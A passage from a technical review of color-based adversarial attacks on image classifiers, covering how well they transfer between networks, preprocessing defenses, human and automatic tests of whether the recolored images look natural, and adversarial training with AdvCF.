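| Unaltered | 19.2% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
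| Hue-and-saturation shift | 78.2% | 36.5% | 46.6% | 23.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 96.2% | 15.9% | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| cAdv | 99.8% | 20.8% | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| ColorFool | 84.1% | 25.3% | 42.6% | 12.6% |
| ACE | 96.9% | 15.5% | 19.4% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 83.8% | 47.7% | 45.3% | 23.8% |

The simple random hue shift from 2018 transfers better than every attack except Natural Color Fool, and it beats that too on ViT-S. The three attacks with the highest white-box rates, cAdv, ACE and ReColorAdv, generally transfer worst. They use gradients to find a modest change that works against one network, while a random hue shift is often large enough to cause errors in any network. Testers can use this table to see how an off-the-shelf attack will perform, but it is little help in judging which method is best at a given strength.

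### Compression, smoothing and gray conversion

One defense that takes little compute is to process each image before classifying it. Bhattad and colleagues tried JPEG compression and feature squeezing, which reduces the number of color levels or smooths the image. They also tested the images on a ResNet-152 and on an adversarially trained version of it. All the images came from targeted attacks on ResNet-50, but here any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

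| Defense | cAdv | I-FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 42.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| 32 levels per channel | 69.7% | 86.7% | 30.5% |
| 16 levels per channel | 38.4% | 28.6% | 12.0% |
| Median filter, 2×2 | 34.3% | 34.3% | 22.0% |
| Median filter, 3×3 | 40.8% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Averaging of similar patches | 54.6% | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 14.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
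| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 12.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

A median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighborhood. Suppose a nine-pixel patch of wall has a red value of 100 everywhere. A pixel attack might change the values to 104, 96, 103, 97, 100, 104, 96, 98 and 102. The median is still 100, so the filter removes the attack. If a recoloring raises all nine values to 140, the median is also 140 and the filter leaves the recoloring in place. JPEG discards mostly fine detail, so it leaves a broad, smooth tint almost intact, even though it discards color detail more aggressively than brightness detail.

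cAdv nevertheless loses more than half of its successes under JPEG, perhaps because its optimization can stop soon after the label flips and leave images close to the decision boundary. Its advantage also disappears with the 2×2 filter, and I-FGSM does better when 32 color levels remain.

Bhattad and colleagues found that taking hints from more color groups, which keeps the colors closer to the original, makes the attack easier to defend against. With hints from one group, 52.3 percent of the images still fooled ResNet-50 after JPEG compression, compared with 38.2 percent for eight groups. The trend is less regular on the two ResNet-152 networks, where the attack did best with two groups.

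Adversarial training lowered cAdv's success rate on ResNet-152 by less than two percentage points. Most of the protection came from using a different network than the one attacked, so the 12.5 percent rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker with the hardened network's gradients would succeed. In the 2025 rating study by Fazlija and colleagues, cAdv had such access and fooled a hardened ResNet-50 on 31 percent of photos.

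Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with stronger JPEG compression, a median filter, random resizing and padding, and conversion to grayscale. AdvCF was the most robust overall. Color attacks were more robust than pixel attacks to the first three operations but less robust to grayscale conversion, which removes the color information they change. ReColorAdv was the most robust to grayscale conversion, probably because it alters brightness more than color.

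A common formula for the gray value is $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. cAdv keeps CIELAB lightness fixed, so its images look almost unchanged in grayscale. The 2018 shift keeps only HSV value fixed. Changing a pixel from red (200, 40, 40) to green (40, 200, 40) raises its gray value from 88 to 134, so part of that attack survives conversion to grayscale. Tone curves also change brightness.

*Natural Color Fool* gives enough figures to weigh the benefit of gray conversion against its cost. These are VGG-19's error rates, again on images made against Inception-v3:

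| Images | No defense | JPEG | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 45.8% | 52.7% | 33.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9% | 26.9% | 34.4% |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 42.1% | 31.1% |
| ACE | 24.1% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

After gray conversion, VGG-19 does almost as well on cAdv's images as on unaltered ones, so the defense removes nearly all of the attack's effect. But VGG-19 makes more errors on cAdv's images in gray than in color. The same is true of ReColorAdv and ACE. Gray conversion clearly helps only against the 2018 shift and Natural Color Fool. Even if every attacker used Natural Color Fool, gray conversion would reduce total errors only if attacks made up more than about 44 percent of the inputs. JPEG compression increases errors in every row.

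Aydin and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy on unattacked images, from 93.7 to 86.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6 to 79.5 percent on the competition photos. An attacker who knows about the conversion can change brightness instead of color, but none of these tests included such an attack.

### Scenes, segmentation and aesthetic scores

Zhao and colleagues also tried AdvCF on three other tasks. In scene recognition, they used the same 600 privacy-sensitive photos as for ACE. AdvCF fooled four networks on at least 98 percent of images when it used their gradients, and on 38 to 79 percent by transfer. The transfer rates are higher than in object recognition, and they suggest this is because scene classifiers are less confident, since different scenes contain many of the same things.

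The usual measure of a segmentation network's accuracy divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by their combined area, then averages over the classes. On 1,449 photos from the Pascal VOC collection, AdvCF cut this score to between 28 and 45 percent of its original value when it used the network's own gradients, and to between 44 and 77 percent when the images were made to fool another network. The networks labeled some objects as background, some background as objects, and some objects as the wrong class. PSPNet was more accurate than DeepLab-v3 on the original photos but lost more accuracy under attack.

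The aesthetic network, NIMA, was much harder to fool. The Nashville and Toaster versions of AdvCF had success rates of only 25.6 and 39.3 percent. Pixel attacks worked on every photo, even when no color value could change by more than one step. The Instagram imitations alone brought the scores of fewer than 2 percent of the photos below the passing score of 5.

Zhao and colleagues take that last result as confirmation that the filters don't make photos less attractive, but the scores come from the network under attack. The comparison also puts AdvCF at a disadvantage, because its loss pulled the photos toward a style people like while pushing their score down. The paper doesn't report results for the plain version, which has no such pull. Still, the network seems fairly insensitive to overall color, so a good NIMA score is weak evidence that a recolored image looks right.

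### A transfer test from 2025

Fazlija and colleagues recolored images to fool their hardened ResNet-50, then tested four ordinary classifiers on the images that fooled it. The table shows the error rates.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| cAdv | 25.5% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
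| Natural Color Fool | 34.4% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 15.3% |

These rates are far below those of 2022, when Natural Color Fool images caused errors of 45 percent or more on ViT-S. The photos here are easier, the transformers are larger and the source network is different, and the data don't show how much each difference contributed. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that color attacks transfer well to vision transformers. ACA, an attack that redraws the whole picture with an image generator, caused errors of 64 to 73 percent on the same four networks, so transferred attacks can fool them.

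Weak transfer does not make a network safe from recoloring, because an attacker who can query the network can try edits on it directly, as ColorFool does.

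## Testing whether people find the images natural

Success rates don't measure whether people would accept a recolored image as an ordinary photo. Researchers usually call an acceptable image "natural", but they have tested naturalness with different questions. Bhattad and colleagues asked which of two images was real. Zhao and colleagues asked which of two altered images people would rather share. Fazlija and colleagues showed one image at a time and asked whether it was real or modified.

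The same image can do well on one question and badly on another. People may want to share a photo with a heavy vintage filter even though it is obviously edited, and they may not want to post a dull, badly lit snapshot that looks unmodified.

| | Bhattad and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which image is real? | Which would you share? | Is this image real or modified? |
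| On screen | A real and an altered image, for three seconds | Two altered versions below the original | One image at a time |
| Answer | A choice | A choice | A rating from −2 to +2 |
| People | 598 | 262 | 346, over six attacks |

### Which image is real?

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers saw a real image and an altered one for three seconds and picked the realistic one. For each attack, the researchers combined 200 altered images with real ones into 600 different pairs, and at least ten people judged each pair. The score is the fraction of judgments in which people chose the altered image, so 0.5 means no preference.

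| Attack | Average largest change, out of 255 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 14 | 0.506 |
| I-FGSM | 13 | 0.497 |
| I-FGSM, stronger | 54 | 0.355 |
| I-FGSM, strongest | 88 | 0.332 |
| cAdv, hints from 2 color groups | 125 | 0.437 |
| cAdv, hints from 4 color groups | 114 | 0.473 |
| cAdv, hints from 8 color groups | 108 | 0.476 |

People noticed smooth recoloring much less than pixel noise. They chose the strongest I-FGSM images as natural only a third of the time, but cAdv's images nearly half the time, even though cAdv's largest color changes were bigger. The low scores for I-FGSM also show that the test can detect images that look unnatural.

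Bhattad and colleagues concluded that workers had a hard time telling cAdv's images from real ones, but the way they formed the pairs makes this conclusion less certain. With 200 altered images, at most 200 of the 600 pairs can show an altered image next to its own original, so at least 400 must have shown two different scenes.

The scores for each class suggest that people often chose the picture they liked better. For cAdv with four color groups, the score was 0.65 for the merganser, a diving duck, and 0.30 for the photocopier. For the weak I-FGSM attack, the scores were 0.75 and 0.27. That attack changed color values by 18 steps at most on average in either class, which is far too little to explain such a difference, so the gap probably doesn't arise just because ducks are easier to recolor convincingly. Across all ten classes, the scores for the two attacks have a correlation of about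 0.98. Bhattad and colleagues acknowledged that people favored some classes.

This preference doesn't systematically help the attack, because ducks and photocopiers appear among the real images too, but it pulls the average toward 0.5. Suppose people decide by subject in 80 percent of trials and choose the altered image in only 36.5 percent of the rest. The score is then $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.365=0.473$, the same as cAdv's. So a score close to 0.5 is compatible with people spotting the recoloring fairly often when they pay attention to it.

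The score of 0.473 is slightly below 0.5. With at least 6,000 judgments, chance would typically move the score by about 0.006, so the gap would be about four standard errors if the judgments were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same people and images recur, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, the result suggests that people noticed a little.

### Which image would you rather share?

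Zhao and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk, but told workers to imagine posting a picture on a site such as Facebook. The screen showed the original photo above two altered versions, each made by a different attack. Workers chose the version they found more acceptable for sharing.

The study used 222 photos on which each of the four attacks had fooled at least one of the networks in the transfer test. To find careless workers, the researchers mixed in control items in which the two altered images were identical. They kept the judgments of the ten most reliable workers for each photo, which left 262 of the 346 participants. The table gives the preferred attack in each pairing and how often people chose it.

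| Pairing | Preferred attack | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv and ColorFool | cAdv | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv and ColorFool | ReColorAdv | 69.7% |
| cAdv and AdvCF | cAdv | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv and AdvCF | ReColorAdv | 67.1% |
| AdvCF and ColorFool | AdvCF | 60.1% |
| cAdv and ReColorAdv | cAdv | 55.7% |

People's preferences form a consistent order, with cAdv first, then ReColorAdv, AdvCF and ColorFool. Even if the ten judgments of each photo counted as one, AdvCF's 60.1 percent against ColorFool would be three standard errors above 50 percent. The preference for cAdv over ReColorAdv would be less than two standard errors above 50 percent, so it could be due to chance.

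Zhao and colleagues examined the images to explain the results. ColorFool often gave unrealistic colors to things outside its four protected categories, and its segmentation mistakes left visible traces. ReColorAdv's images looked like faded prints. cAdv changed smaller areas, while AdvCF recolored the whole picture. People preferred AdvCF when its colors happened to suit the objects and cAdv when they didn't.

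This comparison is fair in that every attack had to recolor the same photos and the researchers had adjusted the attacks to transfer about equally well. cAdv won even with hints from only two color groups, a setting that scored lower in Bhattad and colleagues' study.

The layout is harder to defend because the study showed the original image directly above the two altered versions, which favors whichever attack stays closer to the original. Zhao and colleagues had argued that people normally see an altered image without the original.

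The percentages also can't show whether any of the images are acceptable. People had to choose one of two altered versions, so an attack could win every comparison even if nobody would post its images. The choices included no unaltered photos or ordinary Instagram edits. The study also left out the Instagram-style version of AdvCF, which the researchers designed to make the images more acceptable.

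### Is this image real or modified?

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, as a standard procedure that other researchers could reuse. An earlier outline, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), had noted that studies of unrestricted attacks needed more human evaluations. Some recent studies are still small. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated the realism of damaged-looking traffic signs on a five-point scale, which gave 320 ratings per attack. Seventeen of the raters had a background in computer vision. SCOOTER collects at least 2,500 ratings of each attack's images and as many of real photos.

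Participants come from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Before rating anything, they must read five color-blindness plates correctly, then identify the modified image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these modified images by hand in an online photo editor, so passing the test doesn't require experience with any particular attack.

Each participant then rates 106 images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real photos, fifty come from one attack, and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are badly corrupted photos, which participants should rate as modified, and the other three contain written instructions to choose a particular answer. The software assigns images at random, so a participant doesn't usually see both an altered photo and its original.

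To test the 2018 hue-and-saturation shift, the researchers invited 128 volunteers and kept the ratings of 74. Of the rest, 17 failed the color test, 16 failed the practice pairs, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had other problems. Some people who failed the color test probably had normal vision but hadn't noticed the option "I don't see a digit".

This screening might select people who are unusually good at spotting edits. Fazlija and colleagues checked this for cAdv by adding seven people who had identified only four of the six practice pairs. The average rating of the altered images moved from −1.67 to −1.65, so a slightly easier screening test would have changed the rating little.

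### How the equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups are the same and measures the evidence against that assumption, so it is the wrong test for showing that altered images look like real ones. A study with five inattentive participants would probably have too little data to find a significant difference, and the attack would seem to have passed.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. It supposes that the groups differ by more than a chosen margin, and the researchers need enough data to reject this. Write $g$ for the gap between the average ratings of real and altered images. With SCOOTER's margin of 0.2 points, the researchers have to reject two claims:

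$$g=\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}},\qquad H_1:\; g>0.2,\qquad H_2:\; g<-0.2$$

Rejecting $H_1$ rules out that real images look more real than altered ones by more than the margin, and rejecting $H_2$ rules out the reverse. The attack passes only if both tests give p-values below 0.05. Equivalently, the 90 percent confidence interval for $g$ must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Estimated gap | 90 percent interval | Result |
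|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | The attack passes |
| 0.05 | −0.25 to 0.35 | Too little data to tell |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | The images look different |

These invented examples show why the average gap isn't enough. The first two rows have the same estimated gap, but only the first study has enough data to show that the images are equivalent. SCOOTER calculates the intervals with a statistical model that accounts for each person rating many images and different people seeing different images.

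The margin comes from the first three experiments. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants and computed each group's average rating of the real photos. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, about 0.18 either side of the middle, which they rounded up to 0.2. The margin therefore reflects how much the ratings of real photos vary with the choice of raters. A difference of 0.3 would exceed it, but viewers might not care about a difference that size. This hardly matters for the attacks tested so far, because none comes close to passing.

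### Ratings of six attacks

Each attack was tested on 2,966 photos against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and participants rated only the images that the network mislabeled. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real photos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
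| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The smallest gap is more than five times the margin, and cAdv's is thirteen times. The attacks' images do look different from real photos. An equivalence test can also fail because a study was too small, but here the p-values for $H_1$ were all 1.000, so testing the opposite claim, that the gap is no larger than 0.2, would give a p-value near zero.

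Participants also doubted the real photos, rating them about 0.9 on average in most experiments, slightly below "probably real". When the altered images were subtler, as with AdvPP, people became more suspicious of all the images, rating the real photos only 0.59 and taking about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore more informative than the rating of the altered images alone.

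The diffusion attacks were generally less obvious than the color attacks, but each left traces. DiffAttack smoothed textures and garbled text, AdvPP sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds, and ACA redrew the picture with fewer details. In a seventh experiment, Fazlija and colleagues tested an attack designed to transfer between networks. Its gap was about 1.0, but it fooled the hardened network on only 3.6 percent of photos.

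Surprisingly, the crude hue shift from 2018 looked less modified than cAdv or Natural Color Fool, though Fazlija and colleagues observed that it often gave photos a subtle grayish tint. One likely reason it looked less modified is that participants rated only images that fooled the network. The hue shift succeeded on about 420 photos, which probably needed only a modest change to be misclassified. Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,700, including many difficult photos on which the hue shift would have needed a wild color to succeed or would have failed entirely.

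The same selection affects AdvPP, whose good rating comes from just 241 photos. A fairer ranking would compare the attacks only on photos where every attack fooled the classifier, as Zhao and colleagues did. Fazlija and colleagues have released their images and ratings, so others could try this, although few photos may qualify.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against a model doesn't correlate with how well it escapes human notice, but their averages suggest a strong inverse relationship. The rank correlation between the six attacks' success rates and the average ratings of their images is −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, and the selection of easy photos may explain part of the pattern. Still, we would expect this pattern if fooling a hardened network on more photos takes more conspicuous edits.

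### Why the two studies of cAdv disagree

People chose cAdv's images over real ones almost half the time in one study, but rated cAdv's images close to "definitely modified" in the other. The attack's settings can't explain the difference, because both studies used 50 hints, 4 of 8 color groups and a learning rate of 0.0001.

The studies asked different questions, which explains part of the difference in their results. A worker who has three seconds to choose between a duck and a photocopier may pick the duck without looking closely at the color of either. In SCOOTER, participants judged one image at a time and spent about six seconds on each. They had no second image to compare it with, so liking the subject was no reason to call an image real. Someone can fail to reject a recolored image in a quick comparison and still notice an orange patch on a wall when asked to look for edits.

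The two studies also attacked different networks. Bhattad and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 almost every time, while Fazlija and colleagues used one that another team had adversarially trained against small pixel changes. cAdv fooled that network on only 31 percent of photos, even though any wrong label counted as a success, not just a chosen one. Fooling a more resistant network may require stronger colors. Fazlija and colleagues found cAdv's color patches more pronounced in their images than in the original paper's examples. They suggested that the hardened network might be responsible, or that Bhattad and colleagues had selected particularly good examples.

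In an appendix, Fazlija and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the poor ratings are specific to this network. Using the results of their transfer test, they compared how many ordinary classifiers each image fooled with its human rating. The rank correlation was 0.08 for cAdv and −0.03 for Natural Color Fool, where zero means no relationship. They concluded that an attack's appearance doesn't depend on the network they chose.

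The correlation shows that images which fool more networks don't look noticeably better or worse. It can't show how cAdv's images would look if the attack only had to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, because the hardened network influenced every image in the comparison. Testing that would require making new images and paying people to rate them. Fazlija and colleagues decided against this because repeating all six human studies would have cost about $1,750.

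The instructions also made SCOOTER stricter. They told participants to treat Instagram filters, partial recoloring and "unusual or unnatural coloring" as modifications, and gave a grayscale photo as an example. Under this definition, an attractive recoloring still counts as modified if the participant can tell that someone changed the image. The study's advertised title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard for correct answers.

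SCOOTER therefore measures whether an alert person who is looking for edits can find them. This is a good model of a moderator checking for manipulated pictures, but it is a much harder test to pass than whether someone scrolling past a photo becomes suspicious. Bhattad and colleagues' three-second limit is closer to casual viewing, but their pairs showed different scenes, which makes the result hard to interpret. Researchers could test casual viewing better by having people describe or label the images first, and only afterward asking whether they had noticed anything odd.

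### No ordinary edits for comparison

A rating of −1.67 would be easier to interpret if we knew how people rate a photo with a harmless filter. SCOOTER used ordinary edits in its instructions and practice pairs, but participants didn't rate any in the main study. The corrupted photos in the attention checks can't serve as a substitute because the researchers chose them to be obviously damaged.

If photos with a common Instagram filter also averaged about −1.6, cAdv's images would look edited in much the same way as many pictures online, whereas an average of 0 would mean cAdv's images look far stranger than normal edits. The first result seems more likely for strong filters, because they count as modifications under the instructions, but we can't tell without the comparison.

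Fazlija and colleagues also excluded screenshots and pictures with filters, discoloration, watermarks or colored borders from the real photos. This makes sense for a test of whether people can detect modifications. But many photos on social networks are edited, so a recolored image would stand out less there than in this test.

The missing comparison matters most for attacks based on photo filters. SCOOTER tested six attacks, but not AdvCF, ACE or ColorFool. In another study, people preferred cAdv's images to AdvCF's in 68 percent of comparisons. That doesn't establish that AdvCF would rate below cAdv's −1.67 in SCOOTER, because participants in the other study saw the original, were asked about sharing, and judged images made to fool an ordinary Inception-V3. The best available evidence on AdvCF is that people liked its images more than ColorFool's and less than cAdv's or ReColorAdv's. It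 is unknown how often people would recognize AdvCF's images as modified.

### Can a computed score replace people?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, and many researchers have used automatic scores instead. Fazlija and colleagues computed several of these scores for the same six attacks. The number of images in the table follows from the success rates, and the last column repeats the average human rating of the altered images.

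| Attack | Images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | GPT-4o rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 421 | 1,329 | 0.458 | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.299 | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 147 | 0.346 | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.391 | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.359 | 0.50 | −0.52 |
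| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.278 | −0.63 | −1.16 |

#### Fréchet distance

Fréchet distance compares two collections of images, not individual pictures. A neural network, in this case DINOv2, first turns every image into a list of numbers called features. If $m_r$ and $m_a$ are the average features of the real and altered collections, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_a$ are their covariance matrices, the usual formula is

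$$d=\|m_r-m_a\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_a-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second how differently the features vary. The distance is zero if the two collections have the same averages and covariances.

By this measure, Natural Color Fool is easily the best attack and AdvPP the worst. The Fréchet ranking of all six attacks is exactly the reverse of their ranking by average human rating. Fazlija and colleagues call the good result for Natural Color Fool "especially alarming" because researchers so often use a version of this score to measure realism.

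The ranking may result from the sizes of the collections. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2 percent of 2,966 photos and AdvPP on 8.1 percent, so Natural Color Fool's collection is about eleven times as large. A small collection gives a poor estimate of the covariance matrix. With AdvPP's 241 images, the features can vary in at most 240 independent directions, fewer than the number of features a network such as DINOv2 produces. The random errors in the estimate don't cancel out in the formula and tend to make the distance larger.

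The collections also differ in content. Natural Color Fool's images include nearly all the scenes in the real collection, while AdvPP's include fewer than one in ten. Even 241 unaltered photos would differ from the full collection, because they would show a different mix of animals, vehicles and tools.

The scores fit this explanation, since attacks with more images have lower Fréchet distances, with cAdv the only exception. Fazlija and colleagues also computed the kernel distance, which compares the same features, but its standard estimate doesn't grow just because a collection is small. It ranks the hue shift first and AdvPP second, the two attacks whose images people rated highest. Its ranking of all six attacks has a correlation of 0.43 with the human ranking, compared with −1 for Fréchet distance.

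This explanation is plausible but unproven. Recomputing the Fréchet distance with 241 images from every attack, and comparing each set with its own originals, would test it. Until someone does, the result is only weak evidence that DINOv2 features conflict with human judgment, but it is a good reason not to compare Fréchet distances between attacks with very different success rates.

#### TOPIQ

TOPIQ compares each altered image with its original, which avoids the problem of collection size. Fazlija and colleagues tested it and 14 similar scores against the human ratings of individual images. TOPIQ matched the ratings most consistently, but still poorly. Its rank correlation with them was 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 (for cAdv) and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

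Part of the problem may be noise in the ratings. They were spread over so many images that, on average, Natural Color Fool's images received fewer than two ratings each and cAdv's between three and four. No score could closely match ratings that depend so much on who happened to see each image. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the correlation was still only 0.10, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

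Another problem with scores based on the original is that they measure similarity to it rather than how natural an image looks. ACA redraws the whole picture and has the lowest TOPIQ score, but people thought its images looked less modified than those of DiffAttack, cAdv or Natural Color Fool. An image can be very different from its original and still look like a real photo, which is what unrestricted attacks aim for.

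#### NIMA

The NIMA network predicts how people would rate a photo's quality, without needing the original for comparison. Shamsabadi and colleagues used its scores as their evidence that ColorFool's images look good. On a set of private scenes, the images made to fool ResNet-50 averaged 5.22, compared with 5.02 for the untouched photos. By this measure, random recoloring improved the pictures. But when Zhao and colleagues asked people, ColorFool came last of the four attacks.

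The scores for the 2018 hue shift are no more reliable. The shift lowered the average from 5.23 to 4.80 on ImageNet photos but raised it from 4.91 to 5.01 on CIFAR-10 thumbnails. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest pixel change that fools a classifier, scored 4.93 on ImageNet, well below ColorFool's 5.24. NIMA evidently reacts more to fine noise than to a wall in the wrong color, so it can't reliably rank color attacks by how natural they look.

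#### GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a 2024 model that processes images and text, came closest to the human ranking. Fazlija and colleagues turned the participants' instructions into a prompt and asked the model to rate each image from −2 to +2. If an attack had succeeded on every image, rating all 2,966 altered versions would have cost about $4.90.

The model rated 95.8 percent of the real photos positively. It gave negative ratings to 89.1 percent of the images from the hue shift, 90.2 percent from cAdv, 94.7 percent from Natural Color Fool and 88.7 percent from DiffAttack. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between its average ratings and the average human ratings is 0.77.

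GPT-4o was much less reliable on the other two diffusion attacks, marking only 61.4 percent of ACA's images and 29.5 percent of AdvPP's as modified. It gave AdvPP's images an average score of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. A poor rating from GPT-4o was therefore an inexpensive sign that people would also reject the images, but a good rating didn't show that people would accept them.

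That limitation affects attacks that use a model to check their own output. Song and colleagues' search for editing instructions uses a vision-language model to decide whether an edit is believable. GPT-4o's ratings of AdvPP suggest that such a check could approve images that would look wrong to a person. Newer models may well be better at this, but before relying on their ratings, a tester would need to compare them with human ratings of the same kind of attack. SCOOTER has published human ratings for cAdv and Natural Color Fool, but someone would first have to collect them for AdvCF.

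## Training a classifier on worst-case filter settings

Recolored images that fool a classifier can also serve as training examples. Hosseini and Poovendran retrained their network on random color shifts in 2018. Adversarial training goes further by searching for the worst-case recoloring of each photo and repeating the search as the classifier improves. AdvCF suits this method well because its limits define which recolorings the search may use.

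### The objective and one training step

For a filter, the inner search of the min-max objective runs over curve parameters instead of pixel changes. With $w$ for the classifier's weights and $\theta$ for the filter's parameters, the objective is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\theta\in[1/K,\;\epsilon/K]^{3K}} L\big(w,\,F_\theta(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The exponent is $3K$ because each of the three color channels has its own $K$ parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. One training step works as follows:

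1. Take a batch of 128 labeled photos and start each one with straight curves.
2. Keep the classifier's weights fixed and run AdvCF on each photo for 50 steps.
3. Apply the resulting curves, but keep the original labels.
4. Compute the classifier's loss on the recolored photos and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
5. Throw the curves away, so that the next attack on the same photo starts from scratch against the updated classifier.

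Without the last line, the classifier would train on a fixed set of recolored photos. A curve that fooled the classifier early in training may no longer fool it later, and a different curve may have started to.

The search only approximates the inner maximum, partly because AdvCF's margin loss stops changing once the wrong class's lead reaches $\kappa$. With a small $\kappa$, the classifier trains on curves that cause an error, but not necessarily the largest one.

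### Limits, attack steps and clean images

Zhao and colleagues trained with $K=64$ and $\epsilon=8$. Within these limits, a middle value of 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.11 and 0.89, and any color value can change by at most 122 steps out of 255.

Wider limits on the filter settings prepare the classifier for stronger edits, but they can also teach it to ignore useful colors, because each photo keeps its label however its colors change. If the limits let a lemon turn lime green, the classifier learns to disregard the color difference between lemons and limes. This matters little for CIFAR-10, whose classes, such as ships and horses, can be told apart without color.

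Color matters more for a robot that has to pick up the red block. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies robot-control models that become blind to color when they are made robust to lighting. Its remedy keeps hue fixed during training and varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness over wide ranges. On a task that depends on color, a robot trained this way succeeded in 88.8 percent of trials under a spotlight attack, compared with 45.0 percent when training varied brightness and saturation over narrower ranges. Restricting the kind of color change may therefore work better than restricting its size. A tester could try something similar with AdvCF by using one curve for all three channels, although a shared curve can still shift hues somewhat.

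The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of attack steps. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, about as much work as an ordinary training step, so training with 50 attack steps takes roughly 51 times as much computation. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured for batches of larger photos, attacking all 1.3 million ImageNet photos once would take about a week on their graphics card, and 30 passes over the dataset would take more than seven months. Newer hardware would be much faster, but it would speed up ordinary training by the same factor.

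Mixing in clean images reduces the computation needed for training. Mądry and colleagues' method, which the AdvCF experiment followed, trains only on attacked images. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), which introduced ReColorAdv, used batches that were half clean and half attacked. This halves the number of attacks per batch but gives the worst cases less weight.

### Results on CIFAR-10

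Zhao and colleagues trained the network for 30 epochs, or passes through the 50,000 training images. They chose the version with the best accuracy on 500 unaltered test images and evaluated it on the other 9,500. For comparison, they trained a second network on I-FGSM pixel attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

| Adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AdvCF | Under I-FGSM |
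|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| On AdvCF | 87.2% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| On I-FGSM (L-infinity) | 86.7% | 16.5% | 49.6% |

AdvCF training lowered AdvCF's success rate from about 93 to 38 percent, assuming that photos the network mislabeled before the attack stay mislabeled. The attack also generally needed stronger color changes to fool the trained network, which may make its images easier for people to spot.

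Training on worst-case filter settings lowers accuracy on unaltered photos by 8.4 percentage points. The resulting network makes fewer errors overall than the original only if AdvCF attacks make up more than about 15 percent of the inputs.

The 54.0 percent figure applies only to the settings used in training. When Zhao and colleagues varied the settings at test time, accuracy fell as $\epsilon$ or $K$ increased. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ are an easy test because the training search already covered every curve they allow. Larger values are more informative because an attacker has no reason to stay within the limits the defender chose.

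Repeating this test with wider limits would require more attack steps. The CIFAR-10 attack used a step size of 0.1, which moves each of the 192 parameters by about 0.007 per step if the gradient is spread evenly. At that rate, crossing the permitted range takes about 15 steps at $\epsilon=8$ and 67 at $\epsilon=32$. A 50-step search could not reach the far end of the wider range, so the network would look more robust than it is.

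### Protection against one kind of change

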